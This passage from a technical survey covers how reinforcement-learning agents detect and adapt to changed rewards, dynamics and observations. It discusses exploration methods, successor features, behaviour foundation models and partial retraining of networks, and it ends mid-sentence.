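In a traffic-light simulation, MORPHIN detected an increase in traffic and recovered quickly. It missed a later decrease because the new rewards fell within the range it had already seen and did not cross the test's threshold. Both agents' scores still improved because the task had become easier, but an agent that misses such a change may also miss a chance to improve further.

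### Changes that send no signal

A shortcut away from the agent's usual path, such as the safe lava described earlier, doesn't change the rewards, value errors or prediction errors the agent gets on that path. No test on this experience can detect the shortcut, however low its threshold, so the agent has to try the lava to find it.

Training gives most agents little incentive to look for changes. In a fixed task, exploration wastes reward once the agent has found a good policy, so training usually reduces it. *Adaptive Variance for Changing Sparse-Reward Environments* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2019) describes how several methods lose their exploration this way. Policies that choose actions at random around an average become almost deterministic. Agents that explore where several value networks disagree stop exploring when the networks converge, and bonuses for rarely visited states fade as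 the agent visits those states.

Q-learning agents commonly choose a random action with probability ε and the action with the highest estimated value otherwise. Suppose an agent has four possible moves, and a shortcut requires three specific moves in a row that its old policy would never make. With ε at 0.05, the chance of making them is (0.05 ÷ 4)³, or one in 512,000 attempts. Raising ε to 0.5 increases the chance to one in 512, but makes half of the agent's actions random.

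Lin and colleagues propose making exploration depend on how well the agent expects to do. For a one-step task in which only a narrow range of actions earns a reward, they derive the best spread of actions around the policy's average:

$$\sigma^* = \frac{w}{\sqrt{2\pi e}\;V}$$

where *w* is the width of the successful range and *V* is the expected reward, scaled from 0 to 1. The formula assumes that the successful range is far from the agent's current average action. If the expected reward halves, the spread doubles. This makes sense after a failure, but it does not help with the safe lava, because the old route still succeeds and *V* stays high.

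### Which kinds of exploration help?

In Balloch's comparison of eleven PPO-based agents, the exploration method made a large difference to recovery after a change. The table gives the average recovery time, in millions of steps, for six of the agents, counting only runs that recovered.

| Method | How it explores | Different key opens door | Safe lava becomes deadly | Robot's thigh grows longer |
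|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Its own random choice of actions | 1.50 | 2.56 | 3.40 |
| NoisyNets | Noise in the network's weights | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.69 |
| DIAYN | Random selection among varied behaviours | 1.52 | 3.65 | 1.66 |
| RE3 | Bonus for varied experience | 1.21 | 0.90 | 4.32 |
| RND | Bonus for unfamiliar observations | 1.23 | 4.64 | 2.81 |
| ICM | Bonus for surprising results of its own actions | 1.57 | 7.58 | 4.18 |

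No method was fastest in every test. NoisyNets recovered well from all three changes, while RE3 did well in the grid games but was slower than plain PPO on the robot. Balloch suggests that small random variations work for a robot because its new best movements are close to the old ones. Opening a door with a different key requires a sequence of actions less like the old one, so a method that seeks varied experience has an advantage. Results often varied widely between runs, especially for changes that made a task harder.

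As noted earlier, methods that learned the original task more slowly tended to adapt faster, but this held only in the grid games. *Is Exploration All You Need?* (2024), an earlier account of this comparison, reports that methods that learned the original task faster in robot control also adapted faster.

When lava became safe, DIAYN had the best combined score, 0.970, but plain PPO was close behind at 0.966. ICM and two other methods with exploration bonuses often failed to find the shortcut. Recovery time did not reflect these failures. Six methods, including ICM, had the same recovery time of 20,500 steps, probably because the old route already earned more than 95 per cent of the best possible reward.

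Reactive Exploration, a method by Steinparz and colleagues, directs exploration toward the parts of the world that have changed. It adds the errors of the two prediction networks to the game reward, so the agent earns a bonus for going where its predictions fail. The bonus shrinks as the networks learn the new conditions. Steinparz's team tested the method in a simple world where green items gave 1 point and red items took 1 away, and swapped the colours of the items and background every 500,000 steps. PPO alone failed while the colours were swapped but recovered at once when the original ones returned. PPO adapted quickly to the swap when prediction error made up 85 per cent of the reward weighting and the game reward 15 per cent.

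The statistical test strongly favoured the new method, with a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹², but it treated many measurements from only five runs as separate evidence. Reactive Exploration also builds on ICM, which did poorly in Balloch's tests. One difference is that an agent can see swapped colours wherever it goes, but it can discover that a key now works or that lava is now safe only by trying it.

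DQN did worse than PPO when Steinparz and colleagues reversed the rewards. It had nearly stopped exploring, and its replay buffer still held experience from the old task. When they shrank the buffer and restarted exploration at each change, DQN recovered from abrupt reversals a million steps apart. They had to know the timing of the changes in advance, but a detector could supply it.

### Exploring in proportion to the change

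Entropy scheduling adjusts exploration continuously, without an alarm. Entropy measures how random a policy is, and many algorithms give the agent a small bonus for it. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Drift*, analyse how large the weight on this bonus, λ, should be. If ξ is the amount by which the best policy shifts, the loss at each step has the form

$$C_1\frac{\xi}{\lambda} + C_2\lambda$$

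with constants $C_1$ and $C_2$. The first term is the cost of following the change too slowly, and the second is the cost of acting too randomly. The best weight is proportional to √ξ, so a change four times as large calls for twice the weight. An agent cannot observe ξ, so the practical version uses the 90th percentile of its recent value errors.

Wang and colleagues added this schedule to four algorithms and tested them on 12 tasks. The schedule cut SAC's average recovery time after abrupt changes from 13.96 to 7.74 per cent of total training, and PPO's from 12.12 to 8.43 per cent. The other two algorithms improved by similar amounts.

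However, part of the gain was largely unrelated to the change. On one set of simulated robots, the schedule raised SAC's overall score by 24 per cent even when conditions stayed the same. Compared with steady conditions, abrupt changes lowered the score by 33 per cent for ordinary SAC and 30 per cent for SAC with the schedule, so the schedule hardly reduced the relative loss. The schedule also reduces exploration when value errors are low, which could make an unnoticed shortcut even harder to find.

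### Acting safely before recovery

The old policy may still be unsafe after an agent detects a change. Zollicoffer and colleagues suggest that an agent in a risky setting might stop and let an operator retrain it, but a car in moving traffic cannot always stop. In *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy (2026) proposes restricting an agent's actions when it is unlikely to adapt in time.

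The method summarizes recent experience as a point in a learned space and predicts where that point will be ten updates later. The distance between the two points, *A*, estimates how much adaptation the agent will need. The method compares this with *C*, a limit based on the changes from which the agent recovered safely during training. If the ratio ρ = A ÷ C is above 1, it lowers the highest risk it will accept:

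$$\tau = \tau_0 - \lambda\,\max(0,\, \rho - 1)$$

In this formula, λ sets how strongly the limit tightens. For example, if the normal limit τ₀ is 0.30, λ is 0.2 and the expected change is 1.5 times what the agent can handle, the limit falls to 0.20. If the agent then chooses an action with a predicted risk of 0.25, the method replaces it with the least risky permitted action, or with a cautious fallback if none is permitted. A full version also lowers the training reward for risky actions while the expected change exceeds what the agent can handle.

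Tomashevskiy tested the method on a DQN agent merging into simulated motorway traffic. In the first 1,000 steps after traffic conditions switched, the full version reduced the share of unsafe steps from 6.9 to 4.4 per cent. A version that replaced risky actions but left the training reward unchanged had 5.1 per cent. Later on, that version had the fewest unsafe steps, at 3.1 per cent, compared with 4.0 for the full version and 7.0 for the ordinary agent.

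Conditions had a 50 per cent chance of switching at every step, so each 1,000-step window contained hundreds of further switches. The results therefore show safer driving in constantly changing traffic, but they do not measure recovery from a single change. The experiment also did not test an agent that always restricted risky actions, so it cannot show whether predicting the need for adaptation helped. It did not fully report how well the agent completed the merge either, and an overly cautious driver can be safe without making progress.

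The method learns its forecasts and its limit *C* from past changes, so it suits recurring conditions better than sudden, unprecedented changes. Its restrictions may also slow recovery, because after a change the agent may need to try an action that was dangerous under the old rules.

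## How can an agent switch quickly to a new reward function?

Model-free agents are slow to adapt to a new reward because each Q-value combines where an action leads with how much reward the agent will find there. Successor features represent these separately, so an agent can replace its estimate of the reward and recompute all its values at once. Its performance then depends on which behaviours it has already learned and whether actions still have the same effects.

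### Counting future visits

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, proposed describing each state by the states that tend to follow it. This description, the successor representation, is a table M. For an agent that starts in state *s* and follows policy π, each entry gives the expected number of visits to some state *s′*, with later visits counting for less:

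$$M^{\pi}(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}(s_t = s') \;\Big|\; s_0 = s\Big]$$

Multiplying the visits to each state by the reward R in that state, and adding up the results, gives the value of the starting state:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{s'} M^{\pi}(s,s')\, R(s')$$

Suppose an agent walks once along a corridor of three squares and the discount factor γ is 0.9. From the first square, it expects 1 discounted visit to that square, 0.9 to the second and 0.81 to the third. If the third square holds a reward of 1, the first square has a value of 0.81. If the reward moves to the second square, the first square's value becomes 0.9, and the table of expected visits stays the same.

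The agent learns the table much as it learns Q-values, by correcting each entry towards the current visit plus the discounted visits expected from the next state. This takes many steps, but the agent does not have to repeat them when the reward changes. In the earlier example, a 10-point reward vanished from the end of a route, and a Q-learning agent needed 97 trips to prefer the 5-point option, which it could reach only by turning off ten moves earlier. An agent with a successor representation corrects one number, the reward at the end of the route, and every value along the route changes with it. At the same learning rate of 0.1, it needs seven trips however far the turning is from the reward, as long as it has also stored where the other turning leads. If rewards never vary by chance, it can replace its estimate with the latest reward and switch after one trip.

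### Fish and floes

A table with an entry for every pair of states is impractical for camera images. In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) therefore counted features instead of states. A feature is anything that may affect the reward, such as catching a fish. If φ lists the features that occur at one step and *w* lists the points each is worth, the reward is φ multiplied by *w*. The weights stay the same at every future step, so they can move outside the sum of future rewards:

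$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\big[\phi_{t+1} + \gamma \phi_{t+2} + \dots \mid s,a\big]^{\top} w = \psi^{\pi}(s,a)^{\top} w$$

Here ψ holds the successor features, which are the amounts of each feature the agent can expect in future if it follows policy π. The agent can learn them with any method that learns values, by treating each feature as a reward. To find *w*, it needs only ordinary regression on the features and rewards it has observed.

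Suppose an agent has learned two policies for the game Frostbite. On average, from the start of the game, it catches 8 fish and touches 1 floe under policy A, and catches 2 fish and touches 6 floes under policy B. The table shows each policy's value under four reward functions.

| Points per fish, points per floe | Policy A (8, 1) | Policy B (2, 6) | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 8 | 2 | A |
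| 0, 1 | 1 | 6 | B |
| 1, 1 | 9 | 8 | A |
| −1, 0 | −8 | −2 | B |

The agent can fill in any row without further practice. In the last row, where it loses a point for each fish, it chooses B and expects −2. Avoiding every fish would score 0, but the agent has never learned to do that. Changing the weights only lets it compute correct scores for policies it has already learned.

### Mixing stored policies

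An agent does not have to follow one stored policy for the whole game. Generalised policy improvement, which Barreto and colleagues introduced alongside successor features, compares every action under every stored policy at each step and takes the best:

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i\; \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)^{\top} w$$

Suppose fish and floes are worth 1 point each, with no discounting. Policy A would earn 9 points and policy B would earn 8, so the agent starts by following A. After it has caught six fish, continuing with A would bring 2 more fish and 1 floe, while switching to B would bring 1 fish and 5 floes. The agent switches to B and finishes with 12 points, more than either policy earns alone.

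Barreto and colleagues proved that this rule does at least as well as the best stored policy, apart from a penalty for errors in the stored values. If every stored value is within ε of its true value, this penalty is at most 2ε ÷ (1 − γ).

With a discount factor of 0.99, errors of 0.01 could therefore lower the score by up to 2 points. When each fish is worth −1 point, the theorem guarantees only a score of at least −2. The rule may do better because it can pick actions that neither A nor B would take, but it isn't guaranteed to find the policy that scores 0.

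A second theorem compares the rule with the best possible policy for the new reward. If each stored policy was optimal for its own weights $w_j$, the loss is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max} \min_j \|w - w_j\| + \epsilon\Big)$$

where $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest size the features can have at one step. An agent should therefore do well on a reward close to one it already knows. For distant rewards the bound says little. Suppose that A and B are optimal for weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1), γ is 0.9, $\phi_{\max}$ is 1 and there are no errors. The weights (−1, 0) are 1.41 away from B's, so the theorem allows a loss of 28 points, although the loss in the example is at most 2.

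Barreto and colleagues tested the method in a game with four rooms, where an agent collected three kinds of objects on its way to a goal. The points for each kind changed 250 times, once every 20,000 steps, to random values between −1 and 1. The agent with successor features earned more than twice as much as an agent that reused old policies in a simpler way, which earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. A version that learned features from the first 20 tasks improved faster than one that received perfect features. Barreto and colleagues suggest that the learned features responded almost everywhere in the game, which gave the agent more to learn from.

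These agents had to learn the new weights from experience, but the algorithm relied on information about when the reward changed, because it stored its old successor features and started new ones at that exact moment. In a second test, with a simulated robot arm, the agents also received a description of the current target. They trained on four targets, and their performance on eight others also improved.

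### Learning policies before any reward

The agent has no fish-avoiding policy, so the natural remedy is to store more policies. In *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, Touati and Ollivier (2021) described an agent that learns a continuous range of policies before it receives any reward. With their method, the forward-backward representation, a designer also doesn't have to list features such as fish and floes.

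It trains two networks, F and B, to predict how much time the agent will spend in each state. A list of numbers, *z*, selects one policy from the range. For that policy, the discounted time in state *s′* after action *a* in state *s* is approximately

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z)^{\top} B(s')\,\rho(s')$$

where ρ is how common *s′* is in the training data. F summarizes where the agent is heading, and B summarizes how an agent can get to a state. Once a reward *r* is available, the agent weights B by the reward in each state and takes the average. The result is the task vector, which serves as *z*, and it also picks the actions:

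$$z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho}\big[r(s)\,B(s)\big], \qquad \pi_{z_r}(s) = \arg\max_a F(s,a,z_r)^{\top} z_r$$

The numbers in *z* both describe the reward and select a policy for it. During training, the algorithm picks values of *z* at random and improves the policy for each one, so it learns policies for rewards that nobody has specified. If the two networks fit perfectly, the policy selected for each reward function is optimal. A perfect fit may need as many numbers in *z* as there are combinations of state and action, but a good approximation can need far fewer.

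Training is circular because F has to describe policies that F itself determines. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) presents a simpler version that avoids this by learning predictions for the policy that collected the data, then deriving new policies from those predictions.

Touati and Ollivier tested their agent on reaching chosen places in mazes, with a robot arm, and in Ms. Pacman, where the goal could be any of 148 screen positions. A *z* of about 100 numbers was enough for Ms. Pacman. At its best setting, the method matched a deep Q-network trained specifically to reach goals, and it learned faster in Ms. Pacman. It could also handle rewards that the Q-network could not take as input. To make the agent avoid certain places, Touati and Ollivier subtracted their B values from the goal's, and the agent took a route around those places. They showed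 these routes as examples and did not measure a success rate.

### Behaviour foundation models

Agents that learn many behaviours without rewards, then select one when given a reward, are now often called behaviour foundation models. They are hard to train on a body that falls over easily, because random exploration produces few useful movements. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* by using 29 hours of recorded human motion, which included neither rewards nor the actions behind the movements. They trained a forward-backward agent, Meta Motivo, to control a simulated human body. Another network learned to distinguish the agent's movements from the recorded ones, and the agent received a bonus for movements that this network classified as human.

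Meta Motivo achieved 61 per cent of TD3's score on 45 reward functions, for behaviours such as jumping and moving forward. TD3 is a standard algorithm, and it was trained from scratch for each reward. A larger version of Meta Motivo, with 288 million parameters instead of 25 million, reached 72 per cent. The comparison is demanding because it uses the best of five TD3 runs for each reward.

Meta Motivo took about 12 seconds per reward: 7 to compute the reward for stored states, 3 to find the task vector and 2 to carry out the behaviour for 300 steps. A planner that used the exact simulator scored 18 per cent higher than the smaller Meta Motivo model, but it needed at least 30 minutes for the same number of steps.

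Meta Motivo's lower scores also exaggerate how much worse it behaved than TD3. When 50 people watched clips of both agents, they judged that the two succeeded about equally often on the reward tasks. They found Meta Motivo's movements more natural in 83 per cent of cases and TD3's in 4 per cent. A reward for moving forward does not specify how a person walks, but Meta Motivo could learn that from the recordings.

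Later models use the same approach. BFM-Zero uses forward-backward representations for humanoid robots, and *OMG* (2026) describes how a single policy of this kind can switch between objectives such as copying a motion and reaching a goal. TD-JEPA instead learns its features by predicting the network's internal representation of future states.

Researchers call this ability "zero-shot reinforcement learning", meaning that the network's weights do not change after the reward arrives. The agent still needs information about the reward, usually a large set of states that somebody has labelled with their rewards. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out that such an agent is not built to do well on its first attempt at an unfamiliar task without that data. Meta Motivo's 12 seconds are therefore computing time after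 an announced change, and do not include the time the agent would need to discover a change for itself.

### Finding the reward during play

In *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025) removed the need for labelled data. Their method, OpTI-BFM, lets the agent work out the reward while it acts. After each step, it fits the task vector to all the features and rewards so far:

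$$\hat z_t = \arg\min_z \sum_{i=0}^{t}\big(r_i - \phi(s_i)^{\top} z\big)^2 + \lambda \|z\|^2$$

The last term keeps the estimate small when there is little data. With plenty of data, regression gives the same answer as the average that Touati and Ollivier used if the features are uncorrelated and equally large. Forward-backward training pushes B towards that condition.

Early estimates rest on few observations, so OpTI-BFM also keeps track of which other vectors remain plausible. At each step it draws 128 candidates from this range and follows the one with the highest

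$$\text{score}(z) = \hat z^{\top}\psi(s,z) + \beta \sqrt{\psi(s,z)^{\top} V^{-1} \psi(s,z)}$$

where ẑ is the latest estimate, β sets the size of the bonus and V records how much evidence the agent has about each combination of features. The first term is the return the agent expects from the policy. The second is a bonus for policies whose features it knows little about. If a Frostbite agent has caught several fish but never touched a floe, for example, the bonus favours policies that touch floes. A few landings show what floes are worth, and the bonus shrinks.

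Rupf and colleagues tested the method on three simulated bodies with four reward functions each. Within five episodes, or 5,000 steps, it matched a version of the same agent that had fitted its task vector to 50,000 labelled states. A method that searched for a good *z* by trial and error, without using the link between features and rewards, improved more slowly. Choosing a new policy at every step worked better than waiting for the next episode.

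The regression gives old and new evidence the same weight, which is a weakness when the reward changes during play. An agent with 10,000 steps under the old reward may need another 10,000 before the new evidence counts as much. Rupf and colleagues therefore multiply the weight of each observation by a factor ρ at every later step. If ρ is 0.999, the new evidence counts as much as the old within about 690 steps, however long the old reward lasted. Forgetting old evidence also keeps the agent slightly uncertain, so it continues to explore.

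In a test of this method, a simulated walker's target speed rose or fell during one episode of 30,000 steps. Without forgetting, the agent settled on the first target and then had trouble following the changes. Some forgetting helped it track the target more closely, but with too much it stayed too uncertain and could settle on poor behaviour. The agent wasn't told about the changes and didn't need a separate way to detect them, but someone has to choose ρ, and the best value depends on how quickly the reward changes.

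The method also assumes that the agent receives an informative reward at every step. In the Door Key game, where only reaching the goal gives a reward, nearly every reward the agent observed would be zero. If the goal moved, the agent could soon learn that the old square no longer gave a reward, but it would still have to search for the new goal.

### Rewards that do not fit the features

A fixed set of weights cannot express two of the Frostbite goals that Lake and colleagues proposed, because each goal requires the same event to be weighted differently at different times. An agent that has to finish close to 300 points without going over should catch a fish at 200 points but avoid one at 300. An agent that has to touch every floe exactly once should avoid a floe after landing on it. A designer can add features for the current score or the floes already visited, but only if they anticipate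 such goals before training.

*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that guarantees are also possible for rewards that the features capture only approximately. Forward-backward representations learn their own features and can in principle express any reward that depends on the state, but a short *z* loses detail. In a small maze, Touati and Ollivier found that an agent with only 25 numbers in *z* often stopped right next to its goal instead of reaching it. With 75 numbers, the agent represented the reward much more precisely.

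That agent also shows why a good fit to the reward may not be enough. In a maze of 100 squares, an estimate that puts the reward one square away from its true position is wrong about only two squares, yet an agent that follows it may get no reward. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) therefore argues that task inference should consider the behaviour a task vector produces as well as its error in predicting rewards. Its method, BLS, adjusts an existing estimate to take that behaviour into account. BLS consistently beat earlier ways of finding the task vector with little extra computation, although the right size of adjustment depends on how rare rewards are.

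### Behaviours missing from the training data

A task vector can select only behaviours that training has produced. Meta Motivo did poorly on movements unlike those in its human recordings, including movements on the ground, and it sometimes fell or stood up unnaturally. It observes only its own body, so no reward can make it navigate a building or pick up an object.

More data does not automatically solve this. Tirinzoni and colleagues trained a forward-backward agent on all 30 million steps that a Meta Motivo agent had collected, without letting it act for itself or using the bonus for human-like movement. It did substantially worse than the Meta Motivo agent, even though its data covered the same movements. Grigsby and colleagues report that behaviour foundation models also learn poorly when they gather their own data, because their policies collapse onto a narrow set of behaviours and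 stop producing varied experience.

### When the stored predictions become wrong

Successor features describe the consequences of actions, so a change in dynamics makes them wrong. Suppose the yellow key stops opening the door in the Door Key game. The agent's successor features still predict that fetching the yellow key leads to the green square. Its reward weights are still correct, because reaching the green square would still give a reward. At the locked door, the agent expects no immediate reward and receives none, so the regression has no error to correct. The agent may keep trying the door until it relearns its successor features, which is as slow as relearning Q-values.

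Grigsby and colleagues measured this kind of failure by having a model based on BFM-Zero copy recorded motions with a simulated G1 humanoid robot. The average error in joint position was 117.2 in familiar conditions and 194.7 under unfamiliar wind and gravity, an increase of two thirds. Training under many different conditions reduced the error in unfamiliar conditions to 151.6 but raised it to 132.7 in familiar ones, because a single policy has to compromise between conditions when it has no information about which ones apply.

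Grigsby and colleagues found a sharper failure in ColorGrid, a world of 81 coloured cells, each with a different reward. When the layout stayed fixed, forward-backward and TD-JEPA agents found better cells over six episodes, even though they had not been trained on those rewards. When training included several layouts, the agents no longer adapted. The hybrid that the paper proposes, MetaBFM, therefore also estimates the dynamics from recent experience.

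### People adjust better to new rewards than to new routes

People show a milder version of the same weakness. In 2017, Ida Momennejad and colleagues reported two experiments testing whether people store long-range predictions like those in Dayan's table. In the first, 58 people watched sequences of three pictures that ended in different rewards, and learned which of two starting pictures led to the larger reward. They then saw only the later parts of the sequences, with either the final rewards or the links between the second and third pictures swapped. Finally, they said which starting picture they now preferred.

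Swapping the rewards and swapping the links both reversed the right answer, but people did not see the starting pictures again before choosing. An agent with ordinary Q-values would fail in both cases because its values for the starting pictures would not have been updated. A planner that stores each single step would succeed in both. An agent with a successor representation would adjust to the new rewards but not the new links, since it would still predict the old ending from each starting picture. People adjusted to both changes, but they adjusted significantly more to the new rewards and took longer to answer when the links had changed.

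The second experiment tested one possible explanation, that people simply learn about rewards more easily than about links. In it, 88 people chose their way through the rooms of a castle. In an extra condition, only a reward changed, but this altered which door was best in the second room. A successor representation would fail here as well, because its old prediction for the first room assumed the old choice of door. The odds that people changed their first choice were about half as high in this condition as after a simple swap of rewards, and slightly lower still when the routes changed. An easier time with rewards in general cannot explain the difference between the two reward conditions.

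A mixture of stored predictions and step-by-step planning fits the results better than either alone. Momennejad and colleagues suggest that the brain might also update its predictions by replaying memories during rest. The castle result shows that a change of reward can make a stored prediction fail even when the world works as before, which matters for artificial agents too. Generalised policy improvement reduces this problem by comparing several policies, and forward-backward agents reduce it by storing a policy for each task vector.

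### Keeping predictions stable while the world drifts

If the dynamics change gradually, an agent has to keep updating its successor features without losing what is still useful. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* does this with a chain of up to nine copies of the network's weights. The first copy learns from each new experience, and the others follow at slower and slower rates. For a weight with value $u_k$ in a copy between the first and the last,

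$$\frac{du_k}{dt} = \frac{a\,(u_{k-1} - u_k) + b\,(u_{k+1} - u_k)}{C_k}$$

where $C_k$ is the copy's resistance to change, and *a* and *b* set how strongly its faster and slower neighbours pull on it. A brief disturbance mostly affects the first copy, and the slower ones then pull it back. A lasting change gradually works its way down the chain.

In one test, the reward changed while the dynamics drifted. The agent moved through four simulated rooms with slippery floors, gaining a point for reaching a green box and losing one for reaching a yellow box. Later the two rewards swapped, and then the whole cycle repeated. Throughout, the agent's chance of slipping into a different action rose and fell. The agent with fast and slow successor features reached a good score sooner than agents that applied the same chain to Q-values, protected important weights in other ways, or reset part of the network.

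In a second test, simulated bodies slowly gained and lost mass while they learned to walk or run. The chain of successor features again did best when the changes were large, including when the mass drifted without repeating a cycle. When changes were small, applying the chain to Q-values worked better. Larger ordinary networks still did worse, so extra weights alone do not explain the result.

Continual backpropagation, which had kept the walking ant learning when friction changed abruptly, did worse here than methods that preserve old knowledge. Stability may matter more when change is gradual, because much of what the agent recently learned is still nearly right. The evidence against resets is weaker, since those agents reset their last layer only once, halfway through training. The chain also has practical drawbacks. It requires a basic form of gradient descent instead of the more common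 Adam, and each additional copy slows training.

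## What must be relearned when the observations or the body change?

When a camera blurs or a motor weakens, the agent's goal stays the same and most of what it has learned is still correct. The quickest repair is to update only the part that the change has broken. If someone repaints the walls in the Door Key game, only the encoder (the layers that turn images into internal features) needs updating. If the floor becomes slippery, the encoder can stay as it is, but the agent has to adjust to the new effects of its actions.

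*AdaRL* (2021) builds this principle into the agent's design. The agent learns which quantities its training environments share and which differ. In a new environment, it uses a small amount of data to estimate only the quantities that differ, and its policy takes these estimates as input. Most agents don't separate the two kinds of quantities, so someone has to decide which part of the network to retrain.

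### Matching the repair to the damage

Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, tested the principle on image classifiers, where researchers can damage one part at a time. They added random noise to the weights of one part of a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, then retrained either a single part or the whole network. The table gives the resulting accuracy in per cent.

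| Part retrained | Noise in first block | Noise in second block | Noise in third block | Noise in last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 92.5 | 27.7 | 27.2 | 37.4 |
| Second block | 68.8 | 92.6 | 46.6 | 61.0 |
| Third block | 48.0 | 59.7 | 92.1 | 92.0 |
| Last layer | 33.7 | 34.8 | 62.0 | 91.8 |
| Whole network | 87.8 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 91.3 |

Retraining the wrong part usually left accuracy far below normal. Retraining everything left accuracy nearly five points lower when the damage was in the first block, but less than one point lower when it was elsewhere.

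The best part of the network to retrain also depended on what changed in the data. For blurred or otherwise corrupted photographs, retraining the first block worked best, with 82.8 per cent accuracy compared with 79.9 for retraining the whole network. When the photographs stayed the same but the order of the labels was reversed, retraining the last layer worked best, with 93.8 per cent compared with 85.9.

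A network with two layers shows why. Its output is $v^\top\phi(Bx)$, where *x* is the image, *B* holds the first layer's weights, *v* holds the last layer's weights, and φ replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a camera fault turns every image *x* into *Ax*, where *A* is a distortion that can be reversed. Changing the first layer from *B* to $BA^{-1}$ restores the original output:

$$v^\top \phi(BA^{-1}\,Ax) = v^\top \phi(Bx)$$

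If the images stay the same but every correct output doubles, doubling *v* is enough. Retraining the wrong layer may not work at all. For example, if every number in *v* is positive, no change to the first layer can make the output negative.

Lee and colleagues also proved that in some cases, retraining only the first layer removes all the error, while retraining both layers never does. With few examples, retraining both layers also changes the last layer to fit the new inputs, which can make it respond worse to inputs missing from the sample. The advantage of retraining only one part shrinks as data grows.

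After an unannounced change, the agent has to work out which part to retrain. One method, Auto-RGN, gives higher learning rates to layers whose gradients are large relative to their weights. It did at least as well as full retraining on all seven image datasets, but not as well as retraining each block separately and keeping the best result.

These tests used correctly labelled images, but an agent in a changed environment may have neither labels nor rewards. The choice of which part of the network to update can matter even more in that case. In another test, Lee's team used a method that needs no labels and trains the network to make more confident predictions. On corrupted photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, continually updating the whole network this way cut its accuracy from 46.5 to 1.8 per cent. Updating only the first block instead raised accuracy to 49.0 per cent.

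### Repairing the encoder without rewards

Hansen, Jangir and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment*, introduced PAD, a method that repairs an agent's encoder while the agent works. PAD divides the network into an encoder *e* and a policy head that picks actions from the encoder's features. During training, a third part, *g*, looks at the features of two successive observations and guesses which action the agent took between them. For continuous actions, its error is

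$$L = \big\|\,a_t - g\big(e(o_t),\, e(o_{t+1})\big)\big\|^2$$

During training, a PAD agent learns from both the reward and its error in guessing which action it took. After deployment the reward is no longer available, but the agent still knows which action it took, so it can check its guess at every step. If new colours distort the features, the guesses get worse, and PAD uses the errors to correct the encoder. It makes one correction per step and leaves the policy head unchanged.

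An encoder trained to predict the next features from the action could make the task trivial by giving every image the same features, which would be useless to the policy.

PAD scored higher than the same agent without updates on all nine simulated control tasks with random new colours. Domain randomization, the varied training described earlier, beat PAD on three of them. When an agent trained only in simulation controlled a real robot arm, PAD raised its success rate for pushing a cube across a patterned tablecloth from 64 to 88 per cent (16 to 22 of 25 attempts).

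The tablecloth also increased friction, so this test changed the dynamics as well as the images. In a separate simulated test, the researchers changed the object's mass, size and friction together with the arm's position and speed, and PAD raised success from 48 to 76 per cent. In a shorter account of the method, *Self-supervised policy adaptation during deployment*, Hansen and Wang (2021) explain that guessing the action connects what the robot sees to what its movements do. Adjusting the encoder can therefore make up for some physical changes too.

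PAD assumes that the old policy head is still right for the repaired features, and that improving the guesses also tends to improve the policy. The second assumption failed in a three-dimensional maze where the agent collected objects. Under new lighting, updates based on guessing the action lowered its score from 239 to −460. Updates based on a different task, guessing how far an image had been rotated, raised the score from −84 to 312. A designer has to choose the task before training, without knowing what will change later. If the goal changes, neither task gives the agent any information about the new goal.

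### When the image fails in the middle of a task

A plan that an agent formed just before its images deteriorated can be a better target than a made-up task. *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2026) uses such plans to repair vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. These models usually learn from demonstrations instead of rewards, but a change in the camera image causes the same problem for them.

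Such a model plans a sequence of actions, carries out only the first part and then plans again. If it plans six actions and carries out three, the remaining three cover the same moments as the first three actions of the next plan. The robot normally discards these leftover actions, but a new method, SALT, trains the model to reproduce them from the new image. If fog or blur has just appeared, the leftover actions were planned from a clear view, so training on them pulls the new plan back towards what the robot was about to do. Later updates use the leftover actions from the corrected plans. A detector starts this training when the visual features change more between two plans than they do in normal operation.

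A later part of a network can compensate for some damage to its input. SALT adjusts a few scaling factors in the part of the network that generates actions and leaves the vision encoder unchanged. Across five kinds of image corruption, it raised the success rate of the SmolVLA model from 43.9 to 53.2 per cent and that of the GR00T N1.7 model from 58.7 to 66.0 per cent. On a real robot, it raised average progress through a task from 0.49 to 0.61, where 1 means completion.

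SALT needs the old plan to be right for the current moment. Shifting the leftover actions by four positions removed the whole benefit, and so did using a plan from another attempt at the task. SALT also hardly helped when the images were corrupt from the start, because the robot had never made a plan from a clear view. It would probably also fail if someone moved the target object as the camera blurred, since the leftover actions would still lead to the old place.

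### A new kind of sensor

An old encoder is no use if its inputs no longer exist. Suppose an agent has learned to cross a maze using its own and the goal's coordinates, and a camera image then replaces those coordinates. In *Transfer RL across Observation Feature Spaces via Model-Based Regularization*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) keep what the agent has learned about how its internal features change and use it to train a new encoder.

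On the original task, the agent learns an encoder φ and two small models that work on its features. One model, P̂, predicts the next features after an action, and the other, R̂, predicts the reward. When the sensor changes, the agent starts with a new encoder and a new policy but keeps both models fixed. It then trains on

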